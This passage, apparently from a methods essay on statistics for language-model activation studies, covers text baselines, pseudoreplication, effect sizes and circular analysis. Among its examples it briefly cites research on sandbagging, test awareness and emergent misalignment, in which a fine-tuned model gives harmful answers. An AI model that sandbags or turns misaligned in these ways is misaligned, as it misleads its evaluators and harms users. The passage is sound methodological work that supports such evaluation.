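| Angry and furious | 57.2% | 60.9% | +3.7 |
| Lonely and furious | 92.7% | 98.8% | +6.1 |
| Furious and grateful | 87.5% | 98.0% | +10.5 |

Activations helped distinguish emotions that are easy to tell apart but barely helped with the finest distinctions. This may be partly due to the labels, since people describing the same kind of event might choose "afraid" or "terrified" almost at random. Even so, the overall 63.6% is not enough to support a claim that the model represents ten separate emotions.

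The gap between probes and text-only baselines is largest when the wording is misleading. Choo and colleagues had a language model write 220 requests whose vocabulary points to the wrong answer. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look up live data, but the request already includes the number needed. Across four models, probes identified all three labels for 58–62% of these requests, compared with 36–39% for the baselines. The probes had scored 92–95% on ordinary requests, so they too had relied heavily on surface cues, though they also used other information.

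### What beating a weak baseline fails to show

A probe can beat TF-IDF by a wide margin without finding anything specific to the model. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) compared ways of predicting a score for the state of mind in a text. TF-IDF explained 44% of the variance, hidden states from Qwen 2.5 3B explained 78%, and BGE, a sentence-embedding model, explained 79%. In sorting the texts into tiers, BGE was right 73% of the time and Qwen 62%. Word counts therefore cannot account for the structure, but a general-purpose embedding model captures it just as well as Qwen does.

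Counts of words and short character strings can be a harder baseline to beat than sentence embeddings. On ordinary capability requests, Choo and colleagues got 86.0% from these counts and 84.1% from E5, a sentence-embedding model. A researcher cannot know in advance which baseline will be strongest, so it makes sense to run several and compare the probe with the best.

TF-IDF also misses the confounds that this section began with. The default settings in scikit-learn, the most common software for it, discard punctuation, line breaks and single-letter words. This removes the marks that identify a multiple-choice question, such as "A)" and "B)" on separate lines. A probe like Devbunova's standard one could therefore beat a TF-IDF baseline by detecting layout. Counting strings of characters, including punctuation, partly fixes this. A baseline that uses only the source of each prompt would detect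 the remaining confounds. It would score 100% on Devbunova's four groups, and a similar baseline did almost as well in the sandbagging experiment from the previous section.

Baseline classifiers can perform poorly in small studies because they have too few labelled examples. Lee and Kondor's TF-IDF classifier for toxicity had an AUROC of 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled messages, 0.836 with 500 and 0.668 with 25. TF-IDF has to see each insult with a label, whereas a language model has already learned from its training text that two insults are related. In a study with a few dozen prompts, a large lead over TF-IDF may reflect only this earlier learning. Sentence embeddings are a fairer comparison because they also have it.

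The same applies when the test prompts differ from the training prompts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a TF-IDF classifier and a probe on synthetic conversations, and the classifier did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets. This is a good reason to prefer the probe as a monitor, but it is weaker evidence about what the model represents, because any method that uses similarities in word meaning would have an advantage over TF-IDF, which does not.

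Tests that remove lexical cues can unfairly favor the probe. Lee and Kondor deleted every test message that contained any of TF-IDF's 50 most predictive words for a property. For toxicity, TF-IDF's score fell from 0.904 to 0.751, while the score of a probe carried over from another model rose from 0.951 to 0.969. But they chose the words because TF-IDF relied on them, and they did not remove the messages that were easiest for the probe. Their other test is fairer because it gives toxic and harmless messages similar vocabularies. On that test, TF-IDF scored 0.706 and the probe scored 0.852. On jailbreaks with matched vocabulary, TF-IDF stayed ahead, at 0.828 to 0.778.

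A more direct way to measure what activations add is to train one classifier on the text features alone and another on the text features plus the activations, then compare them on new prompts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* made a similar comparison, using language models prompted or trained to judge the conversations as stronger baselines. Many combinations of probe and language model did better than either alone, which suggests that the output of each contained information that the other's lacked.

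## How many independent observations does the study have?

Even when the prompts in two conditions are well matched, their activations will differ somewhat by chance. A statistical test compares the observed difference with the differences that chance usually produces, and these chance differences shrink as the number of independent observations grows. This number is easy to overstate in studies of activations because one document can produce many hidden states. The document counted in the first section produced 52,192.

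### Pseudoreplication

Hurlbert (1984) named this mistake in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* and illustrated it with bags of leaves on a lake bed. A researcher wants to know whether leaves decompose at different rates at depths of 1 and 10 metres, and puts eight bags at a single spot at each depth. A significant difference between the two sets of bags shows that the two spots differ, but not that depth matters, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. To test for an effect of depth, the researcher has to spread the bags over several spots at each depth.

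The sample size is then the number of spots, because the spot is the experimental unit, the smallest thing the researcher could have assigned to a condition independently of the others. In a study of prompt conditions, the unit is usually the prompt, or the source document if several prompts come from it. Tokens, layers and generated responses are like the bags of leaves.

Taking more samples from the same units makes the problem worse. Hurlbert imagined a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, and a field where one half happens to have 52 beetles per square metre and the other half 50. The researcher sprays one half, counts the beetles in sample squares in each half, and runs a t-test at the 5% level. The table shows how often the test wrongly suggests the herbicide has an effect.

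| Samples or plots per condition | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half sprayed | 6% | 9% | 16% | 42% | 88% |
| Small plots assigned at random | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The test in the first row is a valid test of whether the two halves differ, and they do. The mistake is to attribute the difference to the herbicide. Similarly, 300 responses to each of two prompts will reveal almost any difference between those prompts, even one unrelated to the property under study.

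Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 48 of 176 ecological field experiments, which was 48% of the experiments that used significance tests. Matching the units closely does not prevent it. Some ecologists compared two ponds or enclosures before treatment, found no significant difference, and treated them as identical. But a small sample can easily miss a real difference. Similarly, two system prompts with the same length and layout are still different texts.

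*Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* (Hurlbert, 1993) lists "simple" and "sacrificial" pseudoreplication among the most common errors. In the simple form, each condition has only one unit. In the sacrificial form, each condition has several units, but the analysis pools their samples and ignores which unit each sample came from. Reanalysing the data can correct sacrificial pseudoreplication, but correcting the simple form usually requires new prompts.

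### Prompts as a sample of possible prompts

Psychologists faced the same problem with words. An experiment might find that people respond faster to one type of word than another, and the test would show that the result should hold for new people, but not that it should hold for new words. Herbert Clark made the problem prominent in 1973, calling it "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", though R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* traces it to a 1964 paper by Coleman.

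A factor is fixed if the researcher cares only about the particular items in the study, and random if those items stand for a larger population. As *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains, researchers who study reasoning usually want conclusions about all problems of a certain kind, so they should treat the problems as random. Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this type in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that ignored one source of variation gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, so a test with an intended rate of 5% could give them half the time.

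Treating prompts as fixed is correct when the question is only about those prompts, such as when a company wants to know whether its current system prompt produces different activations from the previous one. But a claim about persona prompts in general needs a sample of persona prompts.

Many studies combine instructions with questions. Suppose a researcher writes P persona instructions and P plain ones, and puts each of them before the same Q questions. If the instructions and questions are independent samples, the estimated difference between the conditions has a variance of

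$$\frac{2\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{Q} + \frac{2\sigma_{\varepsilon}^2}{PQ}.$$

The first variance, σ_P², measures how much instructions within one condition differ. The second, σ_Q², measures how much the effect of condition varies between questions, and the third covers the remaining noise. If all three equal 1, the estimate from a study with one instruction per condition and 100 questions has a variance of 2.03. A study with ten instructions per condition and ten questions also has 100 prompts per condition, but the variance of its estimate is 0.32. Adding questions to the first study cannot bring the variance below 2.

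Using the same questions in both conditions helps, because any overall difference between questions cancels out. Raaijmakers and colleagues raised a similar objection to Clark, arguing that careful matching or counterbalancing of items removes much of the bias (summarised in Schuurman, 2011). Matching helps less with the instructions, since the same instruction cannot appear in both conditions.

### How much each extra token adds

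The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how alike observations from one unit are. Take any number that a researcher can compute at each token, such as a probe's score. Part of its variance comes from differences between prompts (σ_b²) and part from differences between tokens within a prompt (σ_w²). Then

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

The ICC is also the correlation between the scores of two tokens from the same prompt. It is 0 if their scores are no more alike than those of tokens from different prompts, and 1 if every token in a prompt has the same score.

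Averaging m tokens reduces the variance within prompts but not the variance between them. Writing σ² for the total variance, the variance of a prompt's average is

$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}\bigr].$$

The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the true variance to the variance for independent tokens. The effective sample size is the number of tokens divided by the design effect.

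Suppose a study has 20 prompts, ten per condition, each 400 tokens long, and the ICC is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 399 × 0.05, or 20.95, so the 8,000 tokens are equivalent to about 380 independent ones. A t-test that treats all 8,000 as independent produces a t statistic that is too large by a factor of about 4.6, the square root of the design effect. If condition had no real effect, that test would still give a significant result at the 5% level about 67% of the time.

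Lengthening the prompts from 400 to 1,600 tokens raises the effective sample size only from 382 to 395, and no prompt length can raise it above 20/0.05, or 400. Doubling the number of 400-token prompts doubles the effective sample size to 764.

The effective sample size should not replace the token count in an ordinary t-test. The researcher still has to estimate the variation between prompts from only 20 prompts, so the comparison has 18 degrees of freedom, the same as a two-sample t-test on 20 numbers.

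An ICC of 0.05 is not unusually high. The earlier model of averaging, with a topic component of energy s and token noise of energy r, implies an average ICC of s/(s + r). With s = 0.1 and r = 1, this is about 0.09, so a 100-token prompt provides only about as much information as ten independent tokens.

### Layers, heads, responses and paraphrases

Tokens are only one of several things that researchers can mistake for independent observations.

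| What the study counts | Why the observations are dependent | What they can support |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | They share a topic and much of their context | How activations vary within these prompts |
| Layers | Each layer adds to the output of the previous one | Where in the network a difference appears |
| Attention heads | Heads in a layer receive the same input, and all heads train together | How the heads of this model differ |
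| Repeated responses | One prompt produced them all | The range of responses to this prompt |
| Paraphrases | They all come from one source document | Whether a result survives rewording of that document |
| Pairwise distances | Each prompt contributes to many distances | How these particular prompts are arranged |

Agreement between layers may not be independent confirmation. Devbunova's standard probe had nearly the same error rate at every layer tested because the same confound affected all of them. Similarly, testing seven paraphrases of one identity document shows how the model processes that document, but not how it processes identity documents in general.

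Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, shows how much the treatment of attention heads can matter. Retrieval heads copy information from earlier in a text. Bayram compared the size of their query weights, which help determine where a head attends, with those of other heads. Llama 2 7B had 42 retrieval heads among its 1,024 heads, and the difference had a Cohen's d of 0.47. A t-test that treated all the heads as independent gave a p-value of 0.000007. (With these group sizes, the standard t-test would give about 0.003 for this d, so Bayram may have used a different version.)

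Bayram then shuffled the labels "retrieval" and "other" 10,000 times within each layer, so that every layer kept its number of retrieval heads. The p-value rose to 0.43, which suggests that the original difference arose mainly because retrieval heads are concentrated in certain layers. Shuffling within layers also changes the question from whether retrieval heads differ from all other heads to whether they differ from other heads in the same layer.

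For Llama 3.1 8B, the same test gave a p-value of 0.9998, which Bayram treats as showing no effect. But a value so close to 1 is suspicious, because it means nearly every shuffle gave a larger difference than the real labels. This could happen if retrieval heads are concentrated in layers with large weights but have smaller weights than the other heads in those layers. The correlation after controlling for layer was −0.15, which fits that explanation. Subtracting each layer's mean before the comparison would avoid the ambiguity.

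The two remaining models had significant effects in opposite directions, with a d of −0.49 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.50 in OLMo 2 7B. Hundreds of heads from one model are therefore weak evidence about language models in general, since each model counts as one observation for that question.

Running a model again on the same prompt gives the same hidden states for the prompt's tokens, apart from rounding, so repeated runs add no information about them. Sampled responses do vary, but Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, argues that they still are not independent trials, because they all come from the same distribution. More precisely, they are independent samples of what the model does with that one prompt, but they are pseudoreplicates if the claim is about prompts in general. Milička recommends using personas or settings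 that are as diverse as possible, and limiting conclusions to the model and to similar ways of choosing prompts.

Nadaf (2026) applies this principle throughout *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Training a model on narrow bad advice can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf found a small set of directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that seemed to carry this change. When Nadaf removed them from the activations during training, misaligned responses fell from 27.7% to zero. Nadaf computed each statistic within prompt clusters first, then compared clusters. Each cluster is one question with all its paraphrases and responses.

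Nadaf also tabulated how far responses outnumber distinct prompts. The last two columns below use the design effect to estimate how much a naive t statistic would be inflated, assuming equal numbers of responses per prompt.

| Set of responses | Responses | Distinct prompts | Inflation if ICC = 0.2 | Inflation if ICC = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training step | 5,200 | 8 | 11.4 | 25.5 |
| Removing or adding directions | 2,100 | 83 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
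| Number of training subjects | 670 | 52 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

Nadaf gives the inflation, shown in the last column, as roughly the square root of the number of responses per prompt. This is a worst case, in which all responses to a prompt receive the same score.

Nadaf's claim that counting responses as independent leaves the estimate itself unchanged is true only if every prompt has the same number of responses. In the main experiment, eight prompts supplied 1,200 of the 2,100 responses. The baseline rate of misalignment was 27.7% when each prompt counted equally and 23.0% when each response did. The uncertainty changed even more, since Nadaf's 95% interval, based on prompts, runs from 21.3% to 34.6%, while one that treated responses as independent would extend only about 1.8 points either side of 23.0%.

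One of Nadaf's analyses broke the rule, as the paper acknowledges. The analysis used 195 rows from 75 prompts and concluded that any remaining effect was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. Nadaf notes that with the prompt as the unit, the data no longer support that limit and show only that the test failed to find an effect. Pseudoreplication can thus produce false evidence for the absence of an effect as well as for its presence.

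### Distances between pairs

The number of distances grows much faster than the number of prompts. A set of n prompts has n(n − 1)/2 pairwise distances, and each prompt contributes to n − 1 of them. One unusual prompt can therefore make many distances large at once.

Each distance shares a prompt with 2(n − 2) others. If ρ is the correlation between two distances that share a prompt, the variance of the average distance exceeds the value for independent distances by a factor of

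$$1 + 2(n-2)\,\rho.$$

When the prompts are independent, ρ lies between 0 and 0.5. At 0.5, the factor is n − 1, and all the distances count as only n/2 independent distances.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, October 2025) contains an analysis with this problem. The researchers instructed seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own focus, then asked each model to describe its current state in exactly five adjectives. In the control conditions, models first wrote about Roman history, generated ideas about consciousness, or received no initial instruction. A separate text-embedding model converted each set of adjectives into a vector, and the researchers compared the vectors by cosine similarity. The study therefore compared output texts, not hidden states, but the statistical problem is the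 same.

The self-referential responses were more alike, with a mean similarity of 0.657. The t-tests treated every pair as an independent observation. The next table gives the reported number of pairs and the number of responses that would produce it. For example, 139 responses produce 139 × 138/2 = 9,591 pairs. The last two columns show the t statistics recalculated with the formula above, assuming that the similarities have the same variance in both conditions.

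| Condition | Mean similarity | Pairs | Responses | Reported t | t if ρ = 0.1 | t if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referential | 0.657 | 9,591 | 139 | – | – | – |
| History | 0.628 | 8,646 | 132 | 15.8 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Consciousness as a concept | 0.587 | 10,731 | 147 | 38.5 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| No initial instruction | 0.603 | 12,720 | 160 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 2.9 |

All four counts exactly match a complete set of pairs. Seven models with 20 responses each should give 140 responses per condition, so two control conditions have more responses than the described design allows.

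The reported p-value for the history comparison was 1.4 × 10⁻⁵⁵. Correcting for shared responses makes the evidence much weaker, and in the worst case the history difference is no longer significant. The other two differences would still be significant in that case, so the error in the t-tests does not show that the effect is absent.

However, this correction still treats the responses as independent. They come from seven models made by three companies, and the unit of analysis for a claim that different models converge should be the model. Even the models are not fully independent because, as Milička points out, they often share training data or learn from text that other models wrote. About 14% of the pairs also compare two responses from the same model, which can't show convergence between models. These pairs are unlikely to explain the whole result. To produce the 0.029 difference from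 the history condition on their own, their average similarity would have to be about 0.21 higher in the self-referential condition than in the history condition.

A larger problem is that each condition used at most one initial instruction. This is simple pseudoreplication, so reanalyzing the responses can't show whether another self-referential instruction would have the same effect. The self-referential instruction also contains "focus", "present", "self-referential" and "disciplined", and one example response, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, is "Focused, Present, Recursive, Self-referential, Disciplined". The responses may be similar partly because the models repeated words from the instruction. The history instruction could have had a similar effect, since responses to it included "Informative" and "Historical", but it may have supplied fewer suitable adjectives.

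Berg and colleagues repeated their first experiment, on how often models claim to have experiences, with several paraphrases of the self-referential instruction. For the similarity analysis, a stronger design would use perhaps ten separately written self-referential instructions and ten control instructions. The researcher would calculate the average similarity between models for each instruction, then compare the ten self-referential averages with the ten control averages.

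### Choosing an analysis

The simplest solution is to reduce each unit to one number before testing. Hurlbert recommends this as the least error-prone approach and notes that more elaborate methods are no more powerful for detecting a treatment effect. The 8,000 tokens in the earlier example would become 20 averages, which a t-test can compare. Extra tokens still help by making each average more precise. The main drawback is that prompts with very different numbers of tokens give averages of unequal precision, which the t-test doesn't account for.

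A cluster bootstrap draws whole prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the tokens or responses from each one, and recalculates the result thousands of times. The spread of the recalculated values gives a confidence interval. This works even for statistics that have no simple formula. With pairwise distances, the researcher has to exclude the distance between two copies of the same prompt, which is always zero.

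The bootstrap captures variation only in what it resamples. Nadaf notes that resampling prompts shows how a result might change with other prompts, but not how it might change if the model were retrained. Nadaf therefore added a separate term for variation between training runs to some intervals.

A mixed-effects model estimates the variation between units and within them at the same time. For a score y at token j of prompt i, a simple version is

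$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where x is 0 or 1 depending on the condition, β₁ is the difference between conditions, and u is a random shift that all the tokens in a prompt share. This shift is called a random intercept. When the same questions appear in both conditions, the model can also include a random slope, which lets the effect of condition vary between questions.

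Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, prefers mixed-effects models to the older practice of testing subjects and items separately. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* notes that these models use the data without averaging, handle missing values better, and support conclusions about new stimuli as well as new participants. But the researcher has to specify the right random effects, because a model with no random shift for the prompt still treats repeated measurements of the same prompt as independent.

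A permutation test also treats the prompt as the experimental unit if it shuffles condition labels between whole prompts, as in the first section's example. It suits pairwise distances well because each shuffle leaves the distances and the dependence among them unchanged. If the same questions appear in both conditions, the researcher can instead take the difference between conditions for each question and randomly reverse its sign, as Nadaf did for most comparisons. Both versions assume that the labels are interchangeable when condition has no effect. That assumption fails if, for example, all the prompts in one condition come from a single source document.

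All four methods work poorly when there are few units. With three prompts per condition, a t-test on the averages has four degrees of freedom, and the observed difference must be at least 2.3 standard deviations to reach significance at the 5% level. Studies this small can reliably detect only huge differences, and the differences that reach significance tend to exaggerate the true effect.

The bootstrap can be unreliable with only a handful of units because they rarely show the full range of variation. With five prompts and roughly normal data, a standard 95% bootstrap interval for an average contains the true value only about 85% of the time. Nadaf describes a more extreme failure in a test of whether misalignment increased with the number of subjects in the training data. The test had data for only two different numbers of subjects. About a third of the bootstrap samples contained just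 one of the two and had to be discarded, and every remaining sample gave a positive slope. The interval would have excluded zero whatever the true slope was, so Nadaf did not report it.

Mixed-effects models need enough units to estimate each source of variation. *Asymmetrical cross–linguistic semantic activation in Portuguese–English–Chinese trilinguals* examines how a word in one language affects the recognition of its translation in another, using 24 items for each direction of translation. Models with random slopes gave unstable estimates, so the researchers left the slopes out. If the effect varies between items, leaving out the slopes usually makes the estimated effect look more precise than it is.

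Permutation tests have a minimum p-value that depends only on the number of units:

| Units per condition | Ways to split them into two equal groups | Smallest possible two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 462 | 0.002 |

A permutation test needs at least four units per condition to produce a p-value below 0.05, or six pairs if it reverses the signs of paired differences. Adding units to only one condition helps less. With one source document in the first condition and nine in the second, there are only ten ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1.

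A study with one unit in each condition can't measure how much units vary within a condition, so none of these methods can separate the effect of the condition from the peculiarities of the two prompts. In a later reply to critics, Hurlbert noted that some experiments without replicated treatments do allow valid tests, so the design matters as well as the number of units. He had also accepted in 1984 that replication is sometimes impossible, for instance when the unit is a whole lake, and objected only to attaching significance tests to the results. Replication is usually possible in prompt studies because researchers can write more prompts.

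## What does a large effect size show?

With enough observations, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so researchers usually report an effect size as well, most often Cohen's d in comparisons of prompt conditions. The convention that calls a d above 0.8 "large" comes from psychology, where the standard deviation in the denominator usually describes how much people differ. With activations, the standard deviation may describe how much tokens, prompts or pairs of prompts differ. The same result can have a d of 0.2 or 2.8 depending on which standard deviation the researcher uses.

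### Four denominators for one difference

Suppose a researcher scores every token by its position along a direction, and the scores average 0.2 higher in persona prompts than in plain ones. Each prompt has 400 tokens. Scores within a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and the prompts' underlying averages have a standard deviation of 0.1.

| What varies in the denominator | Standard deviation | d |
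|---|---|---|
| Individual tokens in one condition | 1.005 | 0.20 |
| Prompt averages in one condition | 0.112 | 1.79 |
| Prompt averages in both conditions combined | 0.150 | 1.33 |
| Differences between matched prompts | 0.071 | 2.83 |

A random persona token outscores a random plain token only 56% of the time. When token scores are averaged within each prompt, a random persona prompt outscores a random plain prompt 90% of the time. Both figures are correct, because the effect size depends on whether individual tokens or prompt averages are compared.

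Combining the two conditions before calculating the standard deviation adds the difference itself to the denominator. With equal groups, the result is

$$d_{\text{total}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{1 + d^2/4}},$$

which can never exceed 2, however far apart the clusters are.

The last row applies when the same questions appear in both conditions. The researcher takes the difference for each question and divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of those differences. If r is the correlation between a question's scores in the two conditions, this paired version is

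$$d_z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}.$$

The table assumes a correlation of 0.8. At 0.98, the paired value would be 8.9, although the conditions would be no further apart.

Westfall, in *Five different "Cohen's d" statistics for within-subject designs*, uses one simulated dataset to show how much Cohen's d can vary with the way it is calculated. In each of two conditions, 25 people make 50 timed responses, and the mean difference between conditions is 0.052 seconds. Dividing by the standard deviation of single responses gives 0.25. Averaging each person's responses first gives 0.84, and using the paired differences gives 1.35. A conversion formula meant for independent groups gives 1.91, which Westfall considers hard to justify. Researchers have called all of these "Cohen's d", and a reader often can't tell which one a paper used. *Is "sky" bluer than "grass" is green?*, which compares effects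 across earlier studies of word–colour associations, reports both the paired and unpaired versions where the data allow.

### How averaging raises d

The jump from 0.20 to 1.79 comes entirely from averaging. If m is the number of tokens in each prompt and ICC is the intraclass correlation from the previous section, averaging multiplies d by

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}}.$$

This is the square root of the effective number of independent tokens per prompt. In the example, the ICC is about 0.01, and d grows with prompt length as follows:

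| Tokens averaged | 1 | 10 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d between prompts | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.41 | 1.79 | 1.94 |

As prompts get longer, the effect size approaches a limit of 2.0, where only the variation between prompts remains. Two studies of the same model and property could therefore report effects of 0.6 and 1.9 because one used short prompts and the other long ones.

Psychologists know this problem from experiments with repeated trials. In *Multiple Trials May Yield Exaggerated Effect Size Estimates*, Brand, Bradley and colleagues (2010) simulated such experiments and found that effect sizes rose sharply with the number of trials. The rise was smaller when trials were correlated, as the formula predicts, but still substantial in some cases.

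Whether the larger value exaggerates the effect depends on the claim. Brand and colleagues accept that some quantities, such as a test score, are best defined as a combination of many measurements. Similarly, the prompt-level d is the relevant one for a monitor that reads a whole prompt before raising an alarm. But the same d is misleading as evidence that a persona strongly shifts the activations at each token, because the shift in the example is only a fifth of the token-level standard deviation.

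A simple remedy is to show how d changes with the amount of averaging. *Advancing the reporting of pediatric EEG data* describes a tool that does this for recordings of brain activity. The tool draws a fixed number of trials from each participant, calculates d, repeats this 1,000 to 5,000 times, and then repeats the whole process with more trials. A researcher could draw 10, 50 and 200 tokens from each prompt in the same way. This also makes it possible to compare studies with different prompt lengths at the same number of tokens.

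### Directions fitted to the prompts they are tested on

Many studies build a difference-of-means direction, then report how well the conditions separate along it. If a study uses the same prompts for both steps, d can be very large even when the conditions do not differ.

To see why, take n prompts per condition, all from one distribution with covariance matrix S. The diagonal of S holds the variance of each coordinate, and the sum of the diagonal is the trace, written tr S. The difference between the two sample means, w, is pure noise with covariance 2S/n. The researcher scores each prompt by its dot product with w. The gap between the two mean scores is then w · w, which averages

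$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert w\rVert^2 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}\,S}{n}.$$

This is always positive because the direction points from one sample mean to the other. The variance of the scores within a condition averages

$$\mathbb{E}\,[w^{\top} S\, w] = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(S^2)}{n}.$$

Dividing the gap by the square root of the variance gives

$$d \approx \sqrt{\frac{2D}{n}}, \qquad D = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,S)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(S^2)}.$$

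D is the effective number of dimensions. It equals 4,096 if 4,096 coordinates vary equally and independently, and 1 if all the variation lies along a single line. The table gives the effect size d to expect when there is no true difference.

| Prompts per condition | D = 10 | D = 100 | D = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 28.6 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 12.8 |
| 200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

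Anisotropy makes D much smaller than the number of coordinates, but even with D = 100, noise alone produces a "large" effect at 200 prompts per condition. Reducing the expected d to 0.2 would take 5,000 prompts per condition. On new prompts from the same distribution, d along w averages zero, because the noise in those prompts is independent of the noise that determined w.

When the conditions do differ, testing on the fitting data exaggerates the difference, while testing on held-out data understates it. Suppose the variation is equal in all D dimensions and the true d along the ideal direction is δ. Then

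$$d_{\text{same}} \approx \sqrt{\delta^2 + \frac{2D}{n}}, \qquad d_{\text{held-out}} \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 2D/n}}.$$

With δ = 1, n = 50 and D = 100, the prompts used to build the direction give a d of 2.24, and new, held-out prompts give 0.45. The held-out d is a fair estimate of how well this direction works. It is low because 50 prompts per condition are too few to estimate the ideal direction well, so a low held-out d does not rule out a clear difference between the conditions.

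Neuroscientists call this kind of error circular analysis, or double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. In 42% of the papers, at least one analysis selected data using a criterion that was not independent of the test then run on them. The researchers do not conclude that all of these papers were wrong, since the distortion may have been small or irrelevant to the main claim.

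Their demonstration shows that the data must be split before selecting which brain locations to analyze, not just before training a classifier. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the data to select the brain locations that responded differently between conditions. They then trained a classifier on half the scanning runs and tested it on the other half. It identified both the task and the kind of object with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers put through the same procedure. When the researchers selected locations without using the test data, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the kind of object, with only the latter still significantly above chance.

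The equivalent mistake with a language model is to use every prompt to choose the most responsive coordinates or the best layer before dividing the prompts into training and test sets. Selecting on a different comparison does not always avoid the problem. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected locations that responded more to condition A than to condition D, then compared A with B. The true responses to A and B were identical, but they differed significantly at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs. Choosing the layer where one persona differs most from plain prompts could similarly make that persona look more distinctive than another.

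Some language-model papers address this openly. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) computed concept directions and probe weights from the same word pairs, then repeated the analysis with separate halves of the data because the overlap could have inflated their agreement. The agreement remained high. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) states that it fitted a direction to the same 300 prompts used in the evaluation, and includes a control that refits the direction after shuffling the labels. The direction separated repeated from non-repeated cases, but removing it made the model's predictions steadily worse instead of correcting the error under study, so good separation was a poor guide to the error's cause.

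Separability can still be useful for comparing directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured it in 36 datasets with d′, a close relative of Cohen's d. Adding the direction to the activations changed the model's behaviour more reliably in datasets with higher d′. If the datasets are similar in size and dimension, fitting inflates all the values in a similar way, and their ranking may be preserved even when the individual values mean little.

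### The best layer, token position or measure

A researcher who tries 32 layers, four pooling rules and three distance measures can compute 384 effect sizes for the same comparison. As with the best-layer accuracies discussed earlier, reporting only the largest exaggerates the effect, even if all of them are computed on held-out prompts.

The size of this bias depends on how closely the versions agree. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reanalyzed published probes for test awareness and estimated that a model's layers are equivalent to between 4 and 44.5 independent layers. If there is no effect, the chance that at least one of k independent tests gives p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 19% for 4 tests and 90% for 44.5.

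A permutation test can account for the search by repeating it in every shuffle. After each shuffle, the researcher recalculates the result for every layer, pooling rule and measure, keeps the largest value, and compares it with the best real result. Suppose the best of three layers has a d of 0.9. That layer alone reaches 0.9 in 20 of 1,000 shuffles, which gives a p of about 0.02, but the largest of the three layers reaches it in 55, so the correct p is about 0.06. Every shuffle keeps the activations intact, so the test allows for correlations between layers. When the versions use different scales, the researcher first has to standardise each by its own spread across shuffles, or the most variable measure will determine every maximum.

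Each shuffle also has to refit anything the original analysis fitted. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tested probes meant to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark during training. In simulations without such contamination, a bootstrap that kept the fitted probe fixed gave false positives up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a permutation test that refitted it. On real models, allowing for uncertainty in a baseline correction that the test had held fixed raised one result's p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

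Refitting makes the p-value valid but leaves the effect size inflated. With 50 prompts per condition and D = 100, the shuffled directions would also have a d of about 2 on the prompts used to fit them. An observed d of 2.2 would then be unremarkable, but readers can only tell if the shuffled value is reported too.

Noël made this comparison for directions that Manek had published in 2026. Manek built each direction from 204 pairs of prompts. Noël reversed the sign of randomly chosen pairs before averaging, which removed the intended meaning, and used the resulting directions as a shuffled baseline. The score was the largest distance from an AUROC of 0.5 at any layer. The shuffled directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5 7B, the published score was 0.190, while the shuffled directions averaged 0.220 with one prompt format and 0.203 with the other. No model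 exceeded its shuffled baseline by two standard deviations under both formats.

Choosing the best layer explains only part of this. The test set compared artificial multiple-choice questions with real user requests, and a classifier based on word counts separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. When two sets of prompts differ this much, a random direction usually picks up part of the difference. If Δ is the difference between their mean activations, the average squared d along a random direction is roughly

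$$\frac{\lVert \Delta\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,S}.$$

Noël calculated that this would give an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and observed 0.599. The sign of such a separation is arbitrary, but the published score did not depend on it. A held-out result well above 0.5 can therefore come from a direction that contains no information about the property.

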